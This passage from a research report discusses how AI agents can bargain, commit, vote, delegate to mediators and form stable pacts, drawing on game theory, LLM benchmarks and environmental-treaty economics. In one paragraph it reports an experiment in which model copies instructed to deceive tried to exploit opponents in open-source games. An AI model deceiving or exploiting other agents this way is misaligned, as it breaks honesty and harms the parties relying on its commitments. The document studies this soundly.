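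*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by DiGiovanni, describes these choices. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on conflict between AI systems, published it in June 2026. In the model, each agent decides before bargaining what to bind itself to and when, how much to find out about the other's commitments, and how long to prepare. Bargaining begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. It ends either with compatible demands or with each agent carrying out its policy for disagreement.

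Agents can make their commitments conditional, so they have options besides fixing a demand or giving in to whoever fixed one first. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. It would take all 10 against a program that always yields, but settle for 5 against one that holds out for 5. An agent can also commit partially, for instance by binding itself to treat both sides impartially without fixing its exact demand.

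Agent A could also avoid learning what agent B has committed to until A can commit to a more sophisticated program of its own. If A cannot see B's commitments, B gains nothing by committing early to influence A. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because B might do the same, and the two agents may then lock in incompatible demands.

The model does not assume that the agents predict each other's behaviour correctly or reach an equilibrium. This makes it more realistic for agents from separate developers, but the model alone cannot be used to estimate how often they would clash. It covers only two agents at a time and leaves out reputation, which is one of the main reasons an agent might refuse a demand that it is too late to deter.

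### Promises that nobody has to accept

An agent can also bind itself to pay another agent, but a promised payment can leave the recipient worse off if it has no veto, as Geffner and colleagues' example showed. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; journal version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie studied games in which players first make binding offers of payments that depend on the actions chosen. They found that the results are not always efficient, even when everyone has full information and contracts cost nothing.

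A Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual textbook payoffs shows how this can happen.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating. If the other agent cooperates, an agent now gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 by defecting. If the other defects, it gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in either case, so both agents cooperate, which seems to solve the problem.

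But A can do better with a different promise. It promises to return whatever B pays it, which cancels the effect of B's promise, and to pay B 1.1 if B cooperates while A defects. Whatever B does, A now does better by defecting. Since A will defect, B gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. A ends up with 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 instead of 3, and the total falls from 6 to 5.

A can make this move against any promise by B, and B can do the same to A. Each can therefore secure 3.9, but mutual cooperation yields only 6 in total, too little to give both that amount. So no pair of fixed promises that leads to mutual cooperation is stable.

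The result changes if B can refuse A's new promise while B's own promise stays in force. A would then still cooperate to collect the 2.5, and B would defect and get 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. That is more than the 1.1 B would get by accepting, so B refuses. Here, requiring consent blocks a payment that would have reduced the total payoff. Contracts that everyone must accept can even make every equilibrium efficient. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players who take turns making offers get more efficient equilibria, in one particular sense, than players who make them simultaneously.

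### Two fair rules that clash

Two agents can make incompatible demands even if neither is greedy. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested this with agents much simpler than today's language models. They trained the agents separately and then paired them in four games. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid, each have one obvious way to cooperate. There are several ways to cooperate in the other two, which are an asymmetric Coin Game and a repeated game in which the agents can settle on payoffs of 4 and 1 or of 2 and 2.

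In the asymmetric game, two coins appear at a time. The agents can collect the "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. The "disagreement coin" has one agent's colour, and only that agent can take it. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total reward. A norm that also penalises unequal outcomes lets the agent that benefits less take a disagreement coin occasionally.

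In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two, they did somewhat worse even when they had learned the same norm, and much worse when they had learned different ones. Some agents used a form of tit-for-tat, which punishes defection. In the asymmetric Coin Game, these agents sometimes treated another agent's attempt to follow a different fair rule as defection and punished it.

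The researchers then built *norm-adaptive* agents, which accept any norm from a given set. If the other agent seems to be following a different norm, a norm-adaptive agent picks again from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that it classifies as real defection. The researchers scored cooperation from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best possible result under one of the norms. In the asymmetric Coin Game, a first agent that wanted the highest total and a second that also cared about equality scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 when the second agent could accept either norm, and to 0.91 when only the first could.

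When the two norms were swapped between the agents, the score was 0.92 without any flexibility. This is probably because each agent's norm then favoured the other, so neither took anything the other would punish. Two agents can therefore disagree about fairness and still get along, provided neither claims more than the other is willing to give.

An agent that accepts either norm will end up following the other agent's norm whenever that agent accepts only one. Its owner can therefore gain by removing the less favourable norm from its set, just as A gained by committing to 7. If both owners do this, their agents return to the original disagreement. Stastny and colleagues argue that a trade-off between flexibility and protection from exploitation is unavoidable in such games, because others can exploit a policy that cooperates well with many different norms.

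### Making a clash less costly

If clashes can't be ruled out, agents may still be able to limit the damage. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents play a game that leave every agent at least as well off as before, whatever they would otherwise have done. For example, two countries that would go to war over a territory could instead agree to a lottery that gives each the same odds of winning it as the war would, avoiding the losses from fighting.

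DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) study when each agent would have its own reason to adopt such a change. Suppose A and B again demand 7 and 5 out of 10, but a clash now leads to a fight that leaves each with −4. Each owner could add a clause telling its agent to bargain exactly as before, but to walk away with 0 instead of fighting if the demands clash and the other program has the same clause. If both programs have the clause, it saves each agent 4 when the demands clash and has no effect otherwise.

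An agent that refuses the clause faces only the fight it would have faced anyway, so adopting the clause is consent. On the power line, if talks break down, a similar clause could keep the battery idle instead of overloading the line, though the line would still fail on the coldest nights.

The paper shows that each agent can secure at least its payoff under the efficient outcome it likes least. Here that outcome gives all 10 to the other agent, so the guaranteed payoff is 0. The guarantee adds nothing in the earlier version of the example, where a clash already gave both agents 0. It prevents outcomes that are worse for an agent than giving in completely, but does not ensure a fair share.

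The paper guarantees agents only the minimum after a clash, though they may reach better outcomes. It doesn't replace every clash with an equal split because, if A's program offered B something better than the minimum, B could adjust its own program to obtain that offer, even where A would otherwise have got more.

Each agent has its own reason to adopt the clause only if it expects that the other won't bargain harder because of it. In the race above, when a clash leaves each agent with −4, committing to 7 is better than waiting if the other agent's probability of committing is below 2/9 (about 22%). When a clash leaves each with 0, that limit rises to 40%, so an agent that took the milder outcome into account would make aggressive demands more often. The clause must therefore keep demands as they would have been if a clash still meant a fight, and each agent must be able to verify that the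 other's program keeps its demands unchanged in this way.

The proof also assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, choose their commitments independently and at the same time, and can all verify the result. A commitment race violates the timing assumption. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* mentions unpublished work on agents that commit one after another, which needs stronger assumptions about the agents' beliefs.

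### Language models that read one another's strategies

All of this requires agents that can understand each other's programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could predict from the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and descriptive class names removed, and 84% with all names scrambled. Models did worse on programs that make random choices, which matters for a policy like accepting 3 with probability 0.7.

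The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, another model from 2025, write programs to play against each other. They played ten games in a row, and before each new game, each model could see the other's last program and rewrite its own. Some copies were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not do much better than them. Over time, the programs relied less on reading the opponent's code during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, often variants of tit-for-tat.

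In a simulated population where more successful types spread, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative type or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. Readable code therefore did not reliably lead to the cooperative type taking over. The models could also rewrite their programs after every game, so their commitments never lasted long.

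*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code. One player decides whether to share a sum equally or keep it all, after seeing the recipient's written strategy for the same decision. A language model reads both strategies and applies the first player's. Glass considers code a poor basis for such a game. He reports that the three best entries in an open 2013 tournament of programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

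Nine strategies played against each other and against themselves. The one that always kept everything received a share only from the one that always shared. A strategy called Mirror, which shares with those that would share with it, received a share from all except the selfish one. But players gave up little by sharing. With a sum of 60, one share received made up for about five shares given. Glass also wrote the strategies himself, and the model applied them as written, so no player could promise one thing and do another.

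Two of the strategies enforced norms on how players treat third parties. Cooperation Coalition refused to share with players that were generous to exploiters, while Chivalry refused to share with players that would exploit the unconditionally generous. The two therefore punished each other for following their own rules. Both rules were set without seeking anyone's approval, and the conflict remained even though the two could read each other's strategies.

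Partial information may be enough for some cooperation. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that the more programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain. But the Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome. When agents have to divide something, the same transparency also makes a demand for 7 more credible.

It may even encourage such demands when agents sometimes misread each other. Suppose A reads B's program, concludes that B will yield, and is right 88% of the time, the best accuracy Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found on a different task. Demanding 7 then earns A an average of 0.88 × 7 = 6.16, more than the 5 from an equal split. A would make the demand, and in 12% of these cases both would get nothing.

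## Choosing a norm by vote

Agents that insist on different rules may end up with none, even when any of the rules would have helped them all. A vote can choose one rule, but whether that rule binds an agent that voted against it depends on what happens after the vote.

In the benchmark *CoopEval*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, language-model agents vote on contracts and on *mediators*, which are third parties that follow a public rule and to which agents may delegate their decisions. Each agent designs a proposal, and then every agent approves as many of the proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and ties are broken at random.

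### A vote followed by a signature

For each action, a contract in the benchmark sets how many points an agent that takes it collects from the others or gives to them. In the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the winning contract lets any agent that cooperates collect 2 points from the other. Like the fine of 1.5 in the earlier version of the game, this makes cooperating better whatever the other agent does.

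Under the models' instructions, the winning contract takes effect only if every agent signs it after the vote. An outvoted agent can refuse to sign, and then everyone plays the original game. This is the same veto that an agent has in Christoffersen and colleagues' design. But the agents never go back to the runner-up, so an outvoted agent can choose only between the winning contract and no contract. A majority that agrees on harsh terms therefore has the same advantage as a lone proposer.

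### What a mediator does to agents that stay out

A mediator does not need every agent's consent. Each agent decides whether to delegate to it, and the mediator counts those that do and takes the same action for each of them. The remaining agents choose their own actions, and the mediator cannot fine them. It affects them only through the actions it takes for the agents that delegated.

Suppose the mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does.

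| | B delegates | B defects on its own |
|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A defects on its own | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

An agent never does worse by delegating than by defecting on its own, and it does better if the other agent delegates too. A mediator that also cooperated when only one agent delegated would fail, because the other agent could defect and get 3.

The benchmark's Public Goods game has three agents. Each starts with 1 point, and each point contributed returns 0.5 to every agent. If all contribute, each gets 1.5, and if none do, each gets 1. Suppose two agents delegate to the mediator and the third stays out and keeps its point. If the mediator contributes for the two, they get 1 each and the outsider gets 2. If it withholds their points, all three get 1. Withholding leaves the two delegators no worse off and gives the outsider a reason to join, since joining would raise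 its payoff to 1.5. But such a mediator in effect gives each agent a veto, because any of them can end cooperation for all three by staying out.

The outsider gets 1, the same as if nobody had proposed a mediator, so by the baseline test delegating counts as consent. Other mediators could penalize an agent for staying out. In the jamming game where B can hand over 3 units of its output, doing so leaves A with 8 and B with 2. Suppose a mediator makes B hand them over if both agents delegate, and jams on A's behalf if only A does. Once A has delegated, B gets 2 by delegating and −3 by staying out, so B would delegate, but this would be acquiescence rather than consent. The benchmark's mediators cannot treat A and B differently, because they take the same action for every agent that delegates.

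### Results with six models

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Besides the two games above, the models played the Traveler's Dilemma and a Trust Game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other's price. In the Trust Game, one agent decides whether to invest more with another, and the second decides whether to share the returns. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points. They tested every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

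The study compared voting on contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation, which need no proposal. Under repetition, the same agents have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and can see what happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents change partners every round. A simpler system shows an agent its partner's recent record, and a fuller one also shows the records of the agents that partner had met.

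The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff from everyone defecting and 100% is the payoff from everyone cooperating. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common over 1,000 steps. They could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
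|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Simpler reputation system | 32% | – |
| Fuller reputation system | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, selection removed the little cooperation there was. Nearly all of it came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in three of the four games and earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured the models that cooperated successfully. Only the mix of models changed, so this does not show that any model learned to cooperate.

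Contracts did better than mediators in the mixed population mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. With both mechanisms, one good proposal was often enough, because all the agents could adopt it. In Public Goods, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as withholding for every agent, whatever the others did. In the Trust Game, most models met this standard in only 50% to 67% of their proposals. This may be because the agent holding the investment gains 10 by keeping the returns, compared with a gain of 1 for defecting against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a contract needs a larger payment to offset the gain.

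Also, a veto protects an agent only if the agent uses it well. In Public Goods with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had kept their points, and less than the 1.04 it averaged without any mechanism. It probably signed contracts that then lowered its score, and the researchers note that it was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The average is imprecise because Claude's results varied greatly between the three runs.

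Contracts helped less in another game, the Stag Hunt, where agents had little need of them because cooperating is best for an agent as long as the other cooperates too. The average score was 3.67 points without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation and 4.96 with the simpler reputation system. GPT-4o and Qwen had trouble with the contracts, which may be too complicated for weaker models.

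These experiments don't test what happens to an outvoted agent. Except in votes on mediators in Public Goods and on contracts in the Trust Game, at least one proposal had every agent's approval in 70% to 90% of votes. The agents unanimously signed the winning contract even more often. Most votes therefore had no real loser, which is unsurprising in games where everyone gains from mutual cooperation.

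### Cooperation is possible but not guaranteed

The researchers also prove that cooperation can be stable under these mechanisms. If every agent prefers a combination of actions to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, such as mutual defection, the agents can reach the preferred payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium with mediators or contracts. They can also do so with repetition or the fuller reputation system if another round is likely enough.

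In the proof for contracts, all the agents propose the same contract, approve only that one, and sign it if it wins. If another contract wins, they reject it and defect. In the proof for mediators, the mediator follows the preferred plan if every agent delegates to it, and otherwise plays the original equilibrium for those that did. In either case, an agent that departs from the plan gets the worse outcome.

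However, universal defection is also an equilibrium, just as general refusal can be when several agents answer a contract proposal at once. In the mediator table above, neither agent gains by delegating alone. This guarantee is weaker than the one for formal contracts with a single proposer, where every equilibrium is efficient. A vote helps agents settle on one proposal, but they must still expect each other to act on it.

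### Two votes against one

The theorem covers only outcomes that every agent prefers to the original equilibrium. Majority voting matters more when a rule would hurt someone. Suppose A, B and C vote on a rule that raises A's and B's payoffs by 1 each and lowers C's by 3. The rule passes by two votes to one, although it lowers the total payoff by 1.

Under the benchmark's contract procedure, C would refuse to sign and the rule would fail. A and B could not pay C enough to accept it, because together they gain only 2 and C needs at least 3. If agents could sell their votes, C might defeat the rule even in a vote, by buying A's support. A gains 1 from the rule, and B would pay A at most 1 more to support it, so C could buy A's vote for slightly more than 2, which is less than the 3 C would lose under the rule.

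If a majority vote is enough and nobody has to sign, C can comply and lose 3, leave the group, or stay and break the rule. The rule binds C only if C would lose more than 3 by leaving and more than 3 by breaking the rule. If the others fine C 5 for each breach but detect only half of the breaches, C loses 2.5 on average per breach, so it breaks the rule. With a fine of 8, C loses 4 on average, so it complies unless it would lose less than 3 by leaving. Unless the majority can also punish agents outside the group, it cannot take more from C than C would lose by leaving, however large the fine.

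Suppose also that A and B need C's cooperation. The three already work together, which earns A and B 2 each, and all three get 0 if C leaves. The result of the vote then depends on what working together is worth to C.

| C's earnings before the rule | If C stays and complies | If C leaves | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 each, because C leaves |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 each, because C stays |

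When C earns 2, passing the rule makes A and B lose the 2 each had before. If they foresee this, they will not pass it, so C can stop the rule without a formal veto. When C earns 4, A and B need C just as much, but C complies because it would lose too much by leaving. Under the baseline test, this counts as acquiescence, because any refusal would leave C worse off than before the vote. Being needed protects an outvoted agent only if it would not lose too much by leaving, or if it can commit itself to leaving anyway.

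C may still have consented to the voting procedure. Suppose the three agents expect to vote on three rules, each of which would lower a different agent's payoff by 3 and raise each of the others' by 2. If all three rules pass, every agent gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Requiring unanimity, without payments, would block all three, so the agents have a reason to agree in advance to majority voting. If each rule raised the winners' payoffs by only 1, every agent would end up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, and none would have a reason to agree.

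An agent that expects to lose every vote has no such reason either. On the power line, nineteen houses could vote for the evening rule, which costs the battery house 5 a night, without compensating it. If disconnecting would cost the battery house less than that, it would leave, and the line would fail on the coldest nights. To keep it connected, the nineteen would have to pay it, even though they had the votes to pass the rule.

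### When twenty stakeholders must all agree

The 2026 simulation *Bargaining Over Bias* gives an extreme example of how requiring unanimity can fail. Twenty simulated stakeholders negotiate three settings for an AI system that has to treat people fairly: a fairness threshold, the weight given to harm, and a budget for accuracy. Designers usually choose such settings alone.

The simulation ran for 150 rounds and compared four negotiation procedures with a hybrid called Median-then-Nash, which applies a median-based step before Nash bargaining. The stakeholders never reached a agreement when it had to be unanimous. The hybrid reached a result in every round and produced a total stakeholder satisfaction of 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone.

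How often all twenty stakeholders agree depends heavily on how readily each one accepts a proposal. Suppose each accepts it with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance that one stakeholder accepts | Chance that all twenty accept | Expected agreements in 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 54 |
| 90% | 12% | 18 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 1.7 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.1 |

When each stakeholder accepts 70% of proposals, the most likely result is no agreement at all. A modest change in the acceptance rate could turn frequent agreement into none. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, however, ten agents, each of which could veto the plan, agreed more than 99% of the time because all of them gained from it. The failure of unanimity in the simulation is evidence about stakeholders with those preferences and standards, and doesn't show that large groups can never agree.

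The hybrid's perfect record is also partly due to its design. Any set of numbers has a median, and finding it doesn't require anyone's approval. Suppose three stakeholders want to limit the difference in a system's error rates between two groups to 2, 5 and 20 percentage points. The median is 5. If each prefers limits closer to its own, at least two of the three will prefer 5 to any other limit. For a single setting, then, choosing the median gives the same result as majority voting.

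The median is also hard to manipulate. The third stakeholder could claim to want a limit of 90 points, and the median would still be 5. For the same reason, the median does not reflect how badly the third stakeholder would fare under a limit of 5, or whether the others need its cooperation. If it supplied essential data, it could withdraw the data after losing the vote. The simulation measures satisfaction during the negotiation, not whether a dissatisfied stakeholder would keep to the result. Total welfare could also rise while a few stakeholders suffer large losses.

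### Negotiators who represent others

In a large group, a few representatives may negotiate a norm for everyone else. *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006) models this in three stages. Agents or their representatives first agree on a common goal. They then agree on a norm, which consists of obligations that would achieve the goal and sanctions or rewards to support those obligations. Finally, the agents decide whether to accept the norm.

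In the first two stages, a proposal succeeds only if every negotiator accepts it. In one example, three negotiators divide five tasks. The first proposes to do one task itself, give one to the second and give three to the third. The second accepts but the third refuses. The second then proposes to do two tasks itself, give one to the first and give two to the third. Everyone accepts, so the third negotiator's veto has reduced its share from three tasks to two.

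Represented agents have no such veto over the negotiations. In the final stage, they accept a norm if it is stable (agents will follow it) and effective (following it fulfils their desires). Boella and van der Torre include sanctions because some agents could otherwise enjoy the benefits without doing their share. They draw on an account by Conte and colleagues in which agents can accept a norm to avoid punishment, so acceptance in this sense can include acquiescence.

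The model also responds to Tennenholtz's work on social laws, which sets one minimum payoff for all agents. Boella and van der Torre object that a single minimum cannot represent some agents' power to negotiate better deals for themselves. In their model, the common goal must combine the agents' desires without giving full preference to one side when two conflict. This restricts what negotiators may propose but does not make them equally powerful. A year later, Boella and van der Torre (2007) devoted a paper, *Power in Norm Negotiation*, to negotiating power.

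If one negotiator represented every house on the power line that had solar panels or a battery, it might accept the evening rule because most of those houses would gain from it. The battery house would then have to choose whether to comply, resist or leave, as C did after losing the vote.

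## Agreements that only some agents join

If each agent decides for itself whether to join, the norm binds only those that sign, and no agent is outvoted. But an agent that stays out may still benefit from it. The signers then need to know how many of them it takes to make the norm worth keeping, and what they can do about those that don't sign.

In a group of ten identical agents, each can contribute 1, which gives every agent, including the contributor, 0.3. Language models played a game with the same group size and rate of return in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026). If *k* agents contribute, each contributor gets 0.3*k* − 1 and each of the others gets 0.3*k*. A lone contributor loses 0.7, and three contributors lose 0.1 each. Contributors gain only if there are at least four of them, and with exactly four, each gains 0.2. If all ten contribute, each gets 2.

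### Why the pact stops at four

Suppose a pact to contribute takes effect only with at least four signers, and exactly four sign. Each signer gets 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2. A signer that withdraws ends the pact and gets 0, so it stays. An outsider gets 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and would get only 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5 by joining, so it stays out. With five signers, each would get 0.5 but could get 1.2 by leaving. The pact is therefore stable at exactly four signers. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), a review of research on such pacts among countries, calls a pact internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining.

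The pact does not have to specify that it needs four members. *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment* (Hong and Karp, 2012) describes a model in which the members do what is best for them as a group. Three members would decide not to contribute, so when there are four, each knows that its departure would end the effort.

Early work on such pacts, by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco and by Scott Barrett, concerned environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. A treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each country does better by taking part than by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied two models, including a repeated game in which countries can renegotiate. In both, when many countries shared the resource, treaties could achieve little more than countries would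 without cooperating.

In the ten-agent example, the four members of the pact gain 0.2 each and the six outsiders gain 1.2 each, for a total of 8, compared with 20 if all ten contributed. Reducing what each contributor gives up can lower the total further. If each gave up 0.55 instead of 1, two agents would be enough for a pact to benefit its members, and the stable pact would shrink to two. The total would fall from 8 to 4.9, even though the highest possible total would rise from 20 to 24.5.

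This reasoning assumes that an agent expects the others to stay when it leaves. Hong and Karp mention other models with "farsighted" agents, which consider how their leaving would affect the others' decisions. Suppose eight of the ten have signed and each gets 1.4. If one left, the remaining seven would get 1.1 each, and more would leave until only four were left. The first to leave would end up with 1.2, so it does better to stay. So farsighted agents could sustain a pact of eight, though not one of nine or ten.

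### Waiting for the others to sign

Stability determines how many agents sign but not which ones, and each would rather be one of the six outsiders. Dixit and Olson (1997; journal version 2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that economists had overlooked this problem. The Coase theorem holds that people who can enforce voluntary agreements at no cost will reach an efficient result. Dixit and Olson reply that in a truly voluntary agreement, each agent first decides alone whether to take part, and then only the participants bargain. In Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts, by contrast, one refusal cancels the deal for everyone, so no agent can benefit from a contract it refused.

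If the ten agents cannot coordinate on who signs, each might sign with some probability *p*. In equilibrium, signing and staying out must be equally good. Signing gains an agent 0.2 if exactly three others sign, because it brings the pact into force, and loses it 0.7 if four or more others sign, because the pact would have gone ahead without it. So *p* must satisfy

0.2 × P(exactly three others sign) = 0.7 × P(at least four others sign).

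The solution is a *p* of about 0.14. The pact then comes into force only about 4% of the time. Each agent's expected payoff is about 0.03, compared with an average of 0.8 when four agents reliably sign.

Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs could upset the efficient one. The ten-agent example suggests why. An agent that expects nobody else to sign loses nothing by signing, but if attending the talks costs even 0.01, it has a reason to stay away. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, notes that when Dixit and Olson's agents randomise, an efficient result becomes less likely as the number of agents grows.

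When Hong and Lim (2016) had volunteers play Dixit and Olson's game, the results fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups. Theorists also disagree about how general the problem is. In *Confining the Coase Theorem* (2016), Paltseva and Ellingsen find that two players always reach an efficient agreement in their model, while three or more sometimes cannot if participation is voluntary. In *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (2022), negotiations can continue for many rounds, and all the players eventually join one agreement unless the talks break off first. So it matters a good deal whether an agent that misses the first signing can still join.

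### Requiring all ten

The agents could instead raise the pact's threshold so that it takes effect only if all ten sign. Each agent then gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing, so all have a reason to sign, and by the baseline test they consent. But each agent now has a veto. One could refuse to sign unless each of the other nine gives it 1. It would end up with 11 and the others with 1 each, which is still better for them than the 0 they would get without a pact.

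The nine could also ignore the threshold and contribute without the hold-out. The last column of the table shows what the remaining signers would get by doing so after one agent refused.

| Signers required | Payoff of each signer | Payoff of each outsider | Total | Payoff of each remaining signer if one refuses and the rest carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 14 | 0.8 |
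| 10 | 2 | – | 20 | 1.7 |

If one agent refuses to join when the threshold is four, the remaining three don't want to continue. When the threshold is ten, the rule tells the remaining nine to contribute nothing, but each would give up 1.7 by following it. A sensible hold-out would therefore expect them to break the rule and contribute anyway, which would give the hold-out 2.7. A high threshold works only if the agents can bind themselves to contribute nothing when someone refuses. Software agents could do this with programs that contribute only if all ten do, but then a single faulty program would leave everyone with 0.

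### When a group would rather leave

Groups of agents, like individuals, can refuse to join an agreement. An outcome is in the *core* if no group could make all its members better off by leaving and acting on its own. Whether full cooperation is in the core depends on what the remaining agents would do. If one agent leaves and the other nine keep contributing, it gets 2.7 instead of 2, so full cooperation is not in the core. If the remaining agents would stop contributing, full cooperation is in the core, because an agent that left alone would get 0 and even nine that left together would get only 1.7 each.

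Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) reports a result by Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens that, in certain circumstances, no coalition would reject at least one division of the gains. Barrett objects that some papers of this kind rely on punishments that countries would not carry out. In the ten-agent example, nine agents would each have to give up 1.7 to punish the tenth.

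The core also limits what a hold-out can demand. The nine other agents can secure 9 × 1.7 = 15.3 of the total of 20 by themselves, so they will reject any deal that gives the tenth more than 4.7, including the 11 it demanded. The tenth gives up 0.7 by contributing, so the nine could get it to sign by paying it slightly more than that. But this works only for a few agents. If all ten held out for the 2.7 that each could get as the only outsider, they would need 27 in total and have only 20. Barrett likewise argues that payments alone hardly change how much cooperation a self-enforcing agreement can sustain.

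Andrew Critch, who worked on the programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will, proposes a related test. He considers norms that distant civilisations might come to share only by reasoning about one another. He argues that before treating a set of values as common to all of them, one must check that no group of civilisations could together overthrow it. Among the ten agents, the norm "nobody contributes" fails this test because four agents can gain by breaking it together, even though none can gain by breaking it alone.

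### Making it costly to stay out

An agent that contributes 1 gets 0.3 back, so it is 0.7 better off staying out. If outsiders face a sanction above 0.7, each agent does better by joining, whatever the others do. All ten then join and get 2 each. No agent has a veto, because a refusal does not stop the pact.

It is harder to say whether these agents consent. With a sanction of 0.8, an agent that refuses while the other nine contribute gets 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9. That is less than the 2 it would get by joining but more than the 0 it had before the pact, so its signature passes the baseline test. Any sanction up to 2.7 takes back no more than the nine have given it. But an agent that gets nothing from the others' contributions would go from 0 to −0.8 by refusing, so its signature would be acquiescence. Barrett similarly thinks sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, and that it may be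 unfair to use them on a country with no interest in what the treaty protects.

The mildest sanction is to deny outsiders the benefit, which is possible with a shared database but not with clean air. Even this may not bring everyone in. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) shows that an agent may profit by letting others build a good that can be withheld, then negotiating for access. Once the database exists, its members would rather sell access to a latecomer than exclude it.

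### Who pays for the sanction

An agent that punishes an outsider usually loses something too. Suppose the punisher gives up 1 unit for every unit it takes away, so it loses 0.8 by imposing a sanction of 0.8. If the sanction makes the tenth agent join, the nine members gain 0.3 each, or 2.7 together. The group gains more than the punisher loses, but no single member would give up 0.8 to gain 0.3. Each would prefer that another member punish the outsider, which recreates the original dilemma. If giving up 1 unit instead took away 3, the punisher would lose about 0.27, so one member could impose the sanction alone and still come out slightly ahead.

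The pact can solve this by splitting the loss from punishing equally among the nine members, about 0.09 each. Members may never bear that loss, since, as Barrett points out, a sanction that deters everyone never has to be used. But if an agent still refuses and will not change its mind, punishing it only adds to the members' losses. Larger sanctions deter more, but they also harm the members more when carried out, which makes the threat to use them harder to believe.

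Language models may avoid the problem by leaving punishment to someone else. *Internal vs. External* (2026) includes 30 runs in which agents deliberated about the rules of their own society. The agents proposed many penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to administer. They did not propose in any run that an agent give up its own resources to punish another. Those rules require an operator willing to enforce them.

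A sanction that consists of members refusing to deal with outsiders gets stronger as membership grows. Suppose each member's refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.15 and doesn't affect the member's own. With four members, an outsider loses 0.6, less than the 0.7 it saves by staying out, so it doesn't join. With five members, it loses 0.75 and joins. A pact stuck at four members could therefore pay a fifth agent slightly more than 0.1 to join, and the rest would then join without payment. Once a sixth had joined, no member would gain by leaving.

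### Trade bans and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, worked in a similar way. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. Members also banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out could go on trading if it proved that it kept to the limits, so the sanction depended on a country's conduct rather than its membership.

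South Korea, which joined the treaty in 1992, is the OECD's main example of a country that joined because of the bans. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets.

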